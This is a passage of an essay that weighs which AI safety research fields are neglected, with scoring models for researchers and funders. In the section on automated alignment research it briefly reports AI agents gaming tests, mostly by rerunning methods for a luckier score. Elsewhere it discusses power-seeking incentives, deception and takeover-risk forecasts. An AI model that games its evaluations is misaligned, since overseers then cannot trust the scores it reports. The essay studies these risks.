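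In 2020 he guessed that about half of the world's progress in agent foundations happened at MIRI, so the 2024 decision removed the field's main employer. The researchers planned to continue independently. One of them, Abram Demski, reported that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not found funding.

Dovetail, a small research group, has since offered another way to enter the field, through fellowships funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. Dovetail (2025) advertised ten-week fellowships that could extend to a year, in a group of about four to six people plus two leaders. In April 2026 the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised another round, open to strong mathematicians with no experience of AI safety. Related theoretical agendas are just as small. Shallow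 Review estimates that three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned, and that 1 to 10 people study how different minds come to share concepts.

Agent foundations is a small field partly because its results are hard to judge. A post called *Agent foundations* contrasts the field with science, where a theory has to predict observations, and with mathematics, where a theorem doesn't have to describe anything real. Work in agent foundations is meant to describe real agents but can seldom be tested on them, so a newcomer may prove something true without ever learning whether it matters.

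MIRI's decision is a stronger reason for doubt, because its leaders had supported the work for years and knew it well. They thanked the team for "stellar work" and objected mainly to the timing. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median forecast among MIRI researchers was that human-level general AI was nine years away. The objection is even stronger for anyone who expects it sooner. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague at MIRI, disagreed with moving the organisation's focus away from research. She suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety regulation, which could be useful well before anyone solves alignment.

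### Group decisions and accountability

Computational social choice studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. AI developers face this problem whenever the people who rate a model's answers disagree. If 60% of raters prefer blunt medical advice and 40% prefer caution, a developer who trains on the majority view gets a model that is blunt with everyone. A different rule might let the model adapt to the user, or might give more weight to the people a wrong answer could hurt.

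Critch argued for this work on the grounds that governments seldom demand things that look technically impossible. Companies can dismiss a demand as unreasonable if the methods needed to meet it are ten years of research away, but this is much harder if the methods already exist. He therefore advised computer scientists to guess what society will demand of AI over the next 10 to 30 years and to publish honest partial solutions early. He saw interpretability as a response to an existing demand and computational social choice as preparation for a future one, which he thought even more important.

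Researchers can also use this argument to generate topics, but they need to be good at political forecasting. Someone could spend five years on voting rules for AI systems and then find that legislators ask only about children's safety and electricity bills.

Shallow Review estimates that 5 to 15 people work on technical methods that take the diversity of human values seriously, and 5 to 10 on deriving an AI's rules from an idealised public deliberation. Outside AI safety, economists and political scientists have studied voting for generations, and a newcomer could use much of their work. Companies have little reason to do this work, because a developer sells to the user and gains nothing obvious by giving weight to everyone else.

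A field with few specialists can still attract many applicants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for 14 places in a neighbouring field, the study of how AI agents cooperate and collude. That is about 17 applications for each place, and applications had risen by 35% in a year. When places are this scarce, another good applicant adds less than another place would.

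Accountability research develops ways to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do. It includes finding out which system caused a harm, checking whether a developer kept its promises, and making records that nobody can alter unnoticed. The record-keeping would suit a security engineer, who could, within a year, build a logging system and challenge independent teams or AI agents to change an entry undetected. If nobody succeeded, investigators would have better evidence after the next incident.

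Companies do some accountability work for their own purposes, but they have less reason to help outsiders use it against them. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated*, a post from May 2026, rates companies' incentive to automate technical governance, which overlaps with accountability, at 2 out of 5, because doing so would help others regulate them. Critch scored accountability 3 out of 10 for educational value, much lower than agent foundations. A student who wants to learn how to think about AI risk might therefore choose agent foundations, while an experienced engineer who wants to be useful quickly would probably do better in accountability.

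### Power-averse and moral AI

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and a co-author published a list of research areas they considered important for preventing an AI catastrophe. They called two of these areas extremely neglected: making AI systems averse to power and getting them to make moral decisions well.

An AI with almost any goal has some reason to acquire money, access and influence, because these help it succeed. Research on power-averseness tries to remove this incentive. One approach is to have a second model estimate how much power a task requires and to penalise anything beyond that during training:

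score = task reward − λ × (power gained beyond what the task needs)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. An AI that keeps a company's accounts needs to read the invoices, but it would lose points for giving itself the right to approve payments. The difficult part is measuring power. Access rights are easy to count, while influence over the people who grant them is not.

Hendrycks and his co-author knew of only "a handful" of people working on making AI power-averse, and saw many easy projects left to do. They thought the work was neglected because a power-averse AI may be less useful to its owner, especially in war, where no army wants its own systems to hold back unless its rivals' systems do too. A deeper criticism is that the incentive to seek power may be too strong for any training to overcome.

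By 2026, part of the research on power-seeking was no longer neglected. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents outscored 28 experienced researchers, included power-seeking among its ten faults. The agents tried 162 methods on a small model, and the best closed 41% of the gap between the model's original scores and perfect ones. Public tests now check whether a model takes a needless advantage in a text adventure or a short scenario, and agents can work on those tests day and night. No such test covers a highly capable AI with a real opportunity to gain control, so a newcomer should concentrate on how to define and measure power in longer and more realistic tasks.

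Work on moral decision-making has changed even more. Hendrycks and his co-author wanted models that recognise when a moral principle applies, weigh the possible actions, and block the bad ones with a kind of artificial conscience. A "moral parliament" inside the system would let several moral theories influence a decision when they disagree. A handful of people worked on this in 2022, and large companies now fund closely related work. Shallow Review lists 11 outputs on written constitutions and specifications for models and 13 on training a model's character, and names Anthropic as a funder of both.

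Someone who picked moral decision-making from the 2022 list would therefore be at a large disadvantage to the companies that train the models. Work on the moral parliament may still be open to outsiders. Hendrycks and his co-author also warned that few technical researchers have studied ethics, and that those who haven't might produce poor work that becomes influential anyway. That makes the area a better choice for a philosopher who can program than for a typical machine learning graduate.

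They listed a third area, AI systems that can do original moral philosophy, and said nobody was working on it. They gave it their lowest rating for tractability. Some related work has since begun. A 2026 MATS training stream, *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, has fellows build datasets and try out training methods to improve how models reason about concepts.

### AE Studio's search for overlooked ideas

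AE Studio chooses its alignment research by looking for neglected approaches. It describes itself as a team of more than 160 programmers, designers and data scientists, and it funds the research with profits from consulting. According to Shallow Review's page on the programme, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, about 15 people work on it.

One of its projects is self-other overlap. As AE Studio explains, researchers train a model to have similar internal representations when it reasons about itself and about others, while preserving its performance on ordinary tasks. The idea comes from evidence that a similar overlap in the human brain is associated with kindness to others. To deceive someone, a model has to distinguish what it believes from what it wants that person to believe, so making its representations of itself and others more similar might make deception harder. Taken too far,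 the training could also remove distinctions the model needs, such as the one between a user's wants and its own.

AE Studio justifies the whole programme by the number of ideas it can try, each with a small chance of being the one that matters. Suppose there are n untested ideas, each with an independent chance p of success. The chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 100 independent ideas each have a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63%. If each has a chance of one in 10,000, the total is only 1%. The calculation assumes independence, and a hundred ideas that would all fail against a superhuman AI for the same reason are little better than one. Each further idea also adds less. At 1% each, the first adds one percentage point to the chance of success and the hundredth adds 0.37.

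A small team also has to tell good ideas from bad ones quickly. Prototyping on today's models favours ideas that show early results, so the programme could end up pursuing the same easily tested ideas as everyone else.

AE Studio and Hendrycks disagree about what kind of idea to look for. AE Studio wants methods that make a model more capable as well as better aligned, so that developers will keep them as they improve the model. Hendrycks and his co-author wanted research that advances general capabilities as little as possible. AE Studio's criterion makes adoption more likely, but an idea that meets it won't stay neglected for long, because companies will want it. Some of AE Studio's work is already eligible for contracts through procurement marketplaces run by American defence and intelligence agencies. A newcomer may still learn a lot there, since AE Studio provides engineers, research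 managers and computing power for ideas that rarely get any of them.

### Screening a candidate

A field may be empty because it is unfashionable, unfunded, hard or hopeless, though people often cite only difficulty. Each reason calls for a different response. In an unfashionable field, the few people there keep producing results but can't find colleagues, so a newcomer should join them. An unfunded field has capable people who can't find pay, as Demski couldn't in 2024, and it needs a funder far more than another applicant. A hard field makes slow progress even with able people and money, and suits someone with an unusual talent for it. In a hopeless field, repeated attempts have failed for the same reason, and nobody should enter without an idea that avoids that problem.

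The quickest way to find out is to ask two or three people who left. They will tell you more than people who stayed, who have a reason to be hopeful, or people who never tried.

| Question | A pass | A fail |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the field empty? | Limits on an AI's power: companies gain little from them, which says nothing about whether they would work | MIRI's 2017 research programme, if the newcomer can't say what they would do differently |
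| Could a newcomer get guidance and feedback? | A fellowship with a mentor who works on the same problem and reads drafts every week | Moral philosophy by AI in 2022, when nobody was there to say that an idea had already failed |
| What result within a year would show that it is worth continuing? | A theorem that extends a known result to more realistic agents, and that somebody outside the group uses | "A clearer understanding of agency", which no result could contradict |

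Mentors can be scarcer than jobs. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a first cohort of only four fellows. The organiser rejected some applicants because their mathematics was too weak, and others because they were too advanced for him to help or had different interests. Very small fields may have only one or two suitable mentors, so a newcomer should approach them before deciding whether to enter the field. If neither has time, the newcomer can't enter for now, however neglected the field is.

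The theorem in the table resembles a real project. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* announces a talk by Santiago Cifuentes, who extended an existing result that general agents must contain models of their world. The extension covers agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything around them. This brings the theory closer to real AI systems, and another mathematician can check the proof. Whether anyone uses the result is a separate, harder test. The first fellowship's main external outputs were blog posts and a website, which is reasonable for such a small programme but weak evidence of progress on safety.

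The one-year result should be something that could fail to happen. It helps to write it down at the start and show it to a sceptic, because after a year of work almost anyone can find a reason to continue.

### Labour from AI agents

Head counts for 2025 leave out a new kind of worker. In the study by Chen and colleagues, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a method, and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. It then trained a small model, and a separate program scored the result. All five could see one another's findings and build on them. For each test, the score was

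gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model was honest in 40% of cases and training raised this to 85%, the method closed 45 of the 60 percentage points it could have gained, or 75% of the gap. The researchers combined several tests so that a method with no improvement on any one of them scored zero overall. The best methods' results ranged from 26% of the gap closed for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, with 82% for deception.

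The comparison between the agents and human researchers was uneven. The 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. Chen's team implemented the ideas, and the researchers couldn't revise them after seeing a score. The agents' result, by contrast, was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison.

Another part of the study gives better evidence of what people contribute. The team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. For faults with good tests, the team detected no benefit from an experienced researcher's suggestion of where to begin.

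An earlier experiment did let people revise their methods. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, and recovered 23% of the performance that the stronger model loses under weak supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, agents then recovered 97% in five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a total cost of about $18,000. Those hours equal 20 working weeks, and Shallow Review counts 2 to 20 people working on the topic.

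Chen and colleagues paid $150 an hour for people and about $4 an hour for an agent's use of the model. At those prices, agents are better value if an hour of their work is worth more than 2.7% as much as an hour of a person's. Agents in the earlier experiment cost $22 an hour, including the cost of training models, which raises the threshold to about 15%.

To count this effort, the size of a field needs another term:

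x = s + wa + m

where s is the number of safety researchers, wa the useful work of outsiders, and m the work of AI agents, measured in the number of people it replaces. Suppose 100 people work in a field with good tests and 10 in a field without them, and the first field's k is ten times as large. One more person adds the same to either. If agents then do the work of 300 people in the first field and five in the second, the effective sizes are 400 and 15. The next person now adds about 2.7 times as much in the field without good tests, although no human has moved.

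### Why hard-to-measure work may stay short of labour

Agents improve by trying something and seeing whether a score rises. If the only score is a person's approval, they learn to produce work that people approve of, including work with mistakes that people don't notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, gives several reasons why this would be worse than ordinary human error. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. The agents' mistakes may not look like human ones, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for any reviewer to assess. Agents built from the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them may be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

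*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, adds that some alignment methods are unsafe to verify. Researchers can test an idea for a more capable AI by building it, but they can't safely test a method for controlling a superintelligence by building one to see whether it escapes.

People would then be most useful where agents have no reliable score to work with. In the March 2026 note *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa advises funders to stop paying for the capacity to run experiments. He expects AI to make running experiments cheap, but he expects that turning vague worries into precise questions and choosing between research directions will need human judgment for at least another 18 months.

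The May 2026 post on automation scores fields out of 5 on how easy their results are to check and how much companies would gain by automating them. These are some of its scores:

| Field | Ease of checking | Incentive for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 5 | 4 |
| Training models to misbehave for study | 4 | 2 |
| Supervising AI whose work people can't easily check | 3 | 5 |
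| Control | 3 | 4 |
| Technical governance | 3 | 2 |
| Evaluations | 2 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 1 |

If the scores are right, interpretability will be among the first fields to fill with AI labour and agent foundations among the last. But the post's author calls the analysis rough and was still moving into AI safety at the time. Interpretability's score of 5 also rests mainly on probes and steering, where a researcher can see at once whether a change had the intended effect. Checking whether an explanation of a model's thinking is true is much harder. The author accepts that new methods will probably need human insight, and a commenter expected that people would have to make a breakthrough before agents could check much of the rest.

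Some interpretability work is therefore easy to automate, and some is hard. Agents can already tune a probe or search for a better steering vector, but people still have to decide what counts as a correct explanation and whether success on today's models will carry over to later ones. This complicates the advice to judge interpretability by proxy tasks, because a good proxy task comes with a score, and agents are best at work that can be scored. Newcomers to pragmatic interpretability may find that agents can do everything except choose the tasks.

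There are good objections to steering people towards hard-to-measure work. Other sciences have trouble judging research too, and so do companies that want to automate AI development. *Can we safely automate alignment research* presents this as somewhat reassuring, because many people will have commercial reasons to solve the problem. A commenter on the essay replied that progress in AI capabilities eventually increases revenue, while alignment always depends on fallible human judgment. If the commenter is right, companies may learn to judge capabilities research without making alignment research any easier to judge.

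AI may also help theory more than the scores imply. A May 2026 post, *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety*, argues that developers can make AI more capable by trying things until something works, while safety needs a method that works every time. AI that is good at mathematics should therefore favour safety. Such AI would ease the labour shortage in agent foundations and make the field more productive. A commenter thought the harder step was turning concepts into mathematics, which comes before proving theorems. For a newcomer to agent foundations, skill at choosing definitions will therefore probably keep its value longer than skill at proving theorems.

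I think the most serious objection for newcomers is that if AI agents can't do some work because nobody can score it, a person doing that work will also get little feedback. Wentworth's imaginary researcher Alice left a hard problem for that reason. A lack of AI labour makes such a field more neglected, but it doesn't make any particular person better at the work.

Building tests is a way around this difficulty, because a sound test for a new fault makes a large amount of AI labour useful. The tests have to be hard to cheat. Monitors flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts for cheating, mostly for rerunning the same method hoping for a luckier score, and these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* also recommends creating benchmarks now. It forecasts that most research on AI capabilities will speed up tenfold before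 safety research does, though its author spent only about a week on the model behind the forecast.

The last screening question is therefore whether agents will be able to do the work by the time the newcomer is good at it. Finding a new way to train flattery out of a small model fails this screen, since the agents tried 221 methods within a two-day limit. One problem that passes for now is working out what a test for power-seeking should measure in an AI that runs a company's accounts for months.

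## A worked comparison for a researcher and for a funder

Interpretability made up 32.5% of the safety papers that Silva counted for 2025, about 54 times the 0.6% share for agent foundations. If paper shares tracked head counts, about 195 of 600 technical safety researchers would work on interpretability and about 4 on agent foundations. Under logarithmic returns, where one more person in a field of x people adds k/x, interpretability's k would have to be about 54 times as large for the next researcher to add the same to either field. Under square-root returns, where one more person adds k/(2√x), it would have to be only about 7 times as large (√54).

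Neither figure shows where the researcher should go, because both give the k that interpretability would need, and nobody has measured the k it has. The ratio of 54 is also unreliable because Silva found only eight papers on agent foundations for 2025, and two more would have lowered it to about 42. Over all six years, there were 761 papers on interpretability and 37 on agent foundations, a ratio of about 21. The ratio based on safety organisations' staff lists is about 15.

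The gap between 54 and 7 arises partly because k means different things under the two curves. Doubling each field would add 195 people to interpretability or 4 to agent foundations. For the next person to contribute equally in either field, doubling interpretability must achieve about 54 times as much as doubling agent foundations under both curves. Under square-root returns, a doubling is worth more in a larger field even if k is the same, which makes up the difference. Estimating the value of a doubling is therefore safer than estimating k directly, because the choice of curve then matters much less.

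### Three options for a new researcher

Suppose a machine learning engineer is choosing between improving sparse autoencoders, studying how reasoning models reach their answers, and agent foundations. Every number in her comparison is illustrative. The figure of 75 people working on sparse autoencoders is the midpoint of a published range, and the figure of 8 in agent foundations comes from the staff lists. The figure of 15 for reasoning models is a guess, and the values of a doubling are invented.

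| Option | People now | Value of doubling the field | Average value per added person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 75 | 75 | 1 |
| Reasoning models | 15 | 45 | 3 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 32 | 4 |

The last column divides the value of doubling a field by the number of people needed to double it. The next person to join would add somewhat more than this average, but the ranking stays the same if returns follow the same curve in all three fields. Agent foundations starts in first place, even though doubling it would achieve the least.

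Personal fit is how productive someone would be compared with a typical member of the field. The engineer expects to be typical in both kinds of interpretability work and half as productive in agent foundations, which depends on proofs. This cuts agent foundations from 4 to 2 and puts reasoning models first.

People usually misjudge their fit for work they haven't tried, and a month on a small project is short compared with a career. Smith, writing for Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests a format that suits such a trial, in which an early-stage researcher picks a tentative task in a promising setting, works on it for a few days, and then decides whether to keep or change it.

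### Who would do the work otherwise

So far the comparison assumes that the field gains a person. If a laboratory has one vacancy and several good candidates, it gains a person whoever takes the job. The engineer's contribution is then the difference between her work and the runner-up's, plus whatever the runner-up does instead:

r = 1 − q + d

Here q is what the runner-up would have achieved in the post and d is what they achieve elsewhere, both as fractions of what the engineer would achieve in the post. For sparse autoencoders, suppose the runner-up would have achieved 80% as much as the engineer and finds other safety work where they achieve half that, so q is 0.8, d is 0.4 and r is 0.6. For reasoning models, suppose q is 0.5 and d is 0.3, so r is 0.8. If nobody else suitable wants the place in agent foundations, r is 1.

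Fit and replacement overlap because someone who is twice as good as a typical researcher is also further ahead of the runner-up. A higher estimate of fit should therefore go with a lower q. Occasionally d is larger than q because the runner-up moves to something better. In that case, taking the post does more good than the work itself.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, applies this argument to staff at AI companies. He told 80,000 Hours (Reed, 2026) that many safety researchers there should move to governments or nonprofits because of diminishing returns. Researchers tend to think that nobody else is pursuing their agenda, but he expects that their colleagues would take over some of the work if they left. He advises them to think of themselves as safety researchers with broad knowledge that a government could use on many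 questions.

This is a good correction for people who assume that q is zero, but it applies less to those whose employer gives them something unusual to study. Smith attributes some of the success of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic to its being among the first to examine new models and having access to training records that outsiders lack. A job like that can be valuable even inside a well-staffed company, unless the runner-up for the job would have made the same discoveries. Irving also has a stake in the answer, since he co-founded a nonprofit, Resolution, that was hiring at the time.

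### Dead ends and harm

The value of a doubling assumed that each field leads somewhere. Suppose there is a 90% chance of this for either kind of interpretability work and a 50% chance for agent foundations. A dead end can still be useful if researchers show clearly why an approach fails. Irving argues that such a result could lead companies to drop an unsafe training method, move resources to alternatives, or slow down. If a clear failure in agent foundations is worth a fifth as much as a success, the factor is

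0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

This is generous to agent foundations, where a researcher can spend years on an idea without learning whether it has failed. If a failure is unclear, it helps nobody, and the factor would be 0.5. Anyone who already lowered the value of a doubling because the field looked hopeless should skip this step, because it would count the same doubt twice.

The simplest way to account for possible harm is to estimate what share of the benefit it cancels. The comparison uses 0% for agent foundations and 10% for both kinds of interpretability work, because understanding models better might also help companies make them more capable. A share above 100% would make the score negative, and the researcher should stay out of the field however few people work there.

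### How much time is left

Research helps only if it pays off before people need it, so the final factor is the chance that it does. Suppose work on sparse autoencoders takes one year to pay off, work on reasoning models two, and work on agent foundations ten. Informed people disagree enormously about how likely each is to pay off in time.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, with much of it towards the end of that period. A week later, he said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence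 within a year unless developers slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, and defined such intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, said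 2047.

Christiano and the panel differ partly because they addressed different questions. An AI system might seize power without matching good professionals in every occupation, so a takeover could come before the panel's milestone. But Christiano was also describing systems much better than people at almost everything, which would meet most of the panel's definition, so they also disagree on substance.

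The panel's late dates deserve somewhat less weight. The experts answered in April and May 2026, before the hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems that Christiano gives as one reason for his alarm. Their short-term forecasts were also too slow. The median expert expected the best AI to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

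Other forecasts fall in between. In the discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Ryan Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that his median date for AI that beats people at any job was around 2033.

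The engineer can run the calculation with both sets of dates. On the panel's figures, the chance of general AI by 2039 is roughly 80% of 25%, or 20%. Work that produces results in 2036 therefore has at least an 80% chance of coming in time, and the table uses 85%. For the early dates, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, so work that takes one year has about a 67% chance of coming in time. The early-date factors of 50% for two years and 10% for ten years are assumptions consistent with his warning, not his own figures.

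| Running score for the engineer | Sparse autoencoders | Reasoning models | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per added person | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| After personal fit (× 1, 1, 0.5) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| After replacement (× 0.6, 0.8, 1) | 0.60 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| After dead ends (× 0.9, 0.9, 0.6) | 0.54 | 2.16 | 1.20 |
| After harm (× 0.9, 0.9, 1) | 0.49 | 1.94 | 1.20 |
| Final score, late dates (× 1, 1, 0.85) | 0.49 | 1.94 | 1.02 |
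| Final score, early dates (× 0.67, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

### Which assumptions change the ranking

The engineer should study reasoning models on either set of dates. The dates only decide whether agent foundations comes second or last.

Her choice is much more sensitive to the guess that 15 people study reasoning models. If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of a field is worth the same, agent foundations overtakes reasoning models on the late dates once about 29 people study reasoning models. With 60 people, reasoning models would only tie with sparse autoencoders. A field that was neglected a year ago could easily have grown that much, so sending a few emails to find out who works in it now may help her more than thinking further about timelines. Harm matters less, because it would have to cancel more than half of the benefit of work on reasoning models before agent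 foundations caught up.

A mathematician with the same three options might be half as productive as a typical researcher in either kind of interpretability work and one and a half times as productive in agent foundations. With the other numbers unchanged, the scores are:

| | Sparse autoencoders | Reasoning models | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician, late dates | 0.24 | 0.97 | 3.06 |
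| Mathematician, early dates | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The mathematician's choice depends on when general AI arrives. Agent foundations is three times as good as the next option if general AI is decades away, but worse than work on reasoning models if Christiano is right.

Someone unsure about the dates can take a weighted average of the two rows. Agent foundations then comes out ahead once the mathematician gives the late dates 6% of the weight, because it does so well if they are right. That threshold is too low to trust, because if decades remain, other people and AI agents will have time to do the same work, so one person who starts now adds less. Cutting every late-date score to a fifth raises the threshold to 23%. Google DeepMind's team gives extra weight to early dates for a similar reason. Smith writes that the team is uncertain when general AI will arrive but particularly values work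 that pays off within two to five years, because futures where it arrives that soon are the most important to influence.

The ten-year wait for agent foundations may also be an overestimate. Irving expects superintelligence within about two to three years, though he allows that it could take 10 to 20, and he still favours theory. AI models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and check proofs, so he thinks theoretical work may be unusually easy to automate. If automation shortened the wait enough to raise the early-date factor from 0.1 to 0.3, the mathematician's score for agent foundations would be 1.08, more than twice the score for reasoning models. But the AI models' work would also add to the field's effective size, which would reduce the gain somewhat.

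Multiplying six uncertain factors produces a very uncertain score. If all six were 1.5 times too high, the score would be about 11 times too high. Errors usually cancel in part, but a lead of 20 or 30% is still well within the margin of error. A researcher whose top two options are that close should choose the one with the better mentor, or the one that would be easier to leave.

### Dividing a budget

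A funder's question about the same three fields is different, because it can fund more than one of them. The engineer's fit doesn't matter to the funder, but dead ends, harm and timing still do. Suppose the funder gives each set of dates a weight of one half. After adjusting for these factors, the value of a doubling is about 51 for sparse autoencoders, 27 for reasoning models and 9 for agent foundations.

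Suppose the grants will pay for 20 more researchers, which brings the three fields to 118 people. Under the proportional rule, each field's share of the people should equal its share of the total value, which gives 69 for sparse autoencoders, 37 for reasoning models and 12 for agent foundations. Sparse autoencoders already have 75, and the funder can't move the extra six elsewhere, so it divides all its money between the other two fields.

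| | People now | Value per added person now | New posts | People afterwards | Value per added person afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 75 | 0.68 | 0 | 75 | 0.68 |
| Reasoning models | 15 | 1.80 | 17 | 32 | 0.84 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1.13 | 3 | 11 | 0.82 |

The funder puts its first nine posts into reasoning models. By then the field has 24 people, and another person would add no more there than in agent foundations, so the funder begins to support both. A funder that gave everything to the top option would keep funding only reasoning models.

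Uncertainty about dates also has a gentler effect on a funder than on the mathematician, because the funder can adjust its grants by degrees, while the mathematician has to take one job or the other. Agent foundations would get five of the 20 posts with the late dates alone and none with the early dates alone, and it gets three with equal weights.

Spreading money also helps if nobody knows which approach will work. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. As with AE Studio's many ideas, backing several approaches helps most if they would fail for different reasons, and a funder can't tell whether they would from a list of fields with few people.

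The table leaves out other funders' plans and the supply of supervisors. If another funder is about to add ten people to reasoning models, this funder's best split changes from 17 and 3 to 15 and 5. And a field of 15 can't train 17 newcomers at once if only four of its members have time to supervise. In that case the funder should spread its spending over several years, or pay experienced people to supervise first.

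### Small grants that buy information

Much of a funder's uncertainty is about whether a field leads anywhere, and a small grant can reduce it. Suppose a neglected idea would cost $1 million to pursue properly. It has a 10% chance of producing something the funder values at $5 million, and otherwise produces nothing. Funding it outright has an expected value of

0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5

or a loss of $500,000. Now suppose a $50,000 pilot would show whether the idea is good. The funder pays the other $1 million only if it is, so the expected value is

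−0.05 + 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.35

or a gain of $350,000. A grant that will probably find nothing can therefore be worth making when it gives the funder the option to stop.

The pilot's value comes almost entirely from how well it separates good ideas from bad ones, and real pilots do this imperfectly. If 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones pass this pilot, the funder goes ahead 26% of the time and the expected gain falls to $90,000. If half of each kind pass, the pilot is no better than a coin toss and the funder expects to lose $300,000.

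This favours exploratory grants in areas with quick feedback. A few months' salary would pay for several of the two-week explorations Smith recommends, for instance on reasoning models. In agent foundations, the same money may produce only a promising draft, and the funder will know little more than before. A grant there should pay for a result that someone else can check, such as a proof or a counterexample, even if it takes a year.

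Exploratory grants are worth more if the recipients publish their failures, because otherwise three funders may each pay for a pilot of the same bad idea. A requirement to write up negative results takes a week or two of the recipient's time and saves the next funder the price of the pilot.

### When everyone reads the same figures

The calculations so far assume that only one person or funder acts, but advice about neglected fields usually reaches many people at once. Suppose 30 newcomers with average fit for every field read the first table in this comparison, see that agent foundations has the highest value per added person, and join it. The field grows from 8 people to 38. Under logarithmic returns, the value per added person falls from 4 to 0.84, below the 1 for sparse autoencoders. The last people to join would have done more good in sparse autoencoders, even though that field is considered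 crowded.

The best division would have sent 16 of the newcomers to reasoning models and 14 to agent foundations. All 30 read the figures correctly but went to the same field, so the group achieves about 23% less than it could have.

Irving acknowledged the problem when he told laboratory researchers to leave. If they all left together, he said, "that probably would be bad", but he thought the realistic question was about one person at the margin. That is right for each listener alone, but a podcast has many listeners, so anyone giving such advice needs to estimate how many will follow it. Few people leave good jobs because of an interview, so his advice is probably safe. A training programme that told its whole intake to enter the same small field would risk overcrowding it.

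Delays make the problem worse, because counts of researchers are often a year old when people read them, and a newcomer may then train for two more years. During that time the field looks just as empty to everyone else considering it, and it may fill up, as evaluations did after 2023.

A newcomer can reduce the risk by basing the calculation on the number of people likely to be in the field when they start. For agent foundations, expecting 14 arrivals lowers the estimated value per added person from 4 to 1.45. Training programmes, fellowship announcements and job advertisements help estimate how many people will arrive.

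Relying on estimates alone can also lead to the opposite mistake, where everybody expects a rush, stays away, and leaves the field empty. People avoid both mistakes more easily when they publish their plans. Funders could tell one another which areas they intend to support in the coming year, and people in a small field could keep a public list of who is about to join and which problems they will take. Programmes can also admit people in stages, so that the sixth person can look at the new numbers after the first five have started.

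If the 30 newcomers can't share plans, each could toss a coin between reasoning models and agent foundations, and the group would usually end up close to the best division. Choosing by personal fit would also divide the group, with better results, because the mathematicians would go to agent foundations and the engineers to reasoning models. This is another reason to give personal fit a large role in the decision, since people who rank fields only by head count will all choose the same one.

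### Checking someone else's claim

These questions are a quick test of any claim that a field is crowded or neglected.

1. What did they count, and how carefully? Staff, papers and money can give very different ratios. Even *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, whose reviewers went through a year of papers, forum posts and tweets, gives only rough staff estimates.
2. How old is the count, and who has joined since? For a field of 15, a dozen arrivals matter more than most arguments about its importance.
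3. Did they count the alternative in the same way? Academics and AI agents belong in both totals or in neither.
4. What would doubling the field achieve? Someone who can't describe what the extra people would do has no basis for saying whether the field needs them.
5. Why do others stay away, or keep coming? Low pay is a much weaker warning than repeated failure.
6. Whom is the advice for? An engineer, a mathematician and a funder can use the same figures and correctly reach three different decisions.
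7. When does the work have to pay off? A recommendation that gives no date may depend on a forecast the listener rejects.
8. How many other people are hearing this, and does the speaker gain if they act on it? Someone who is hiring may well be right, but it is worth asking a person who isn't.
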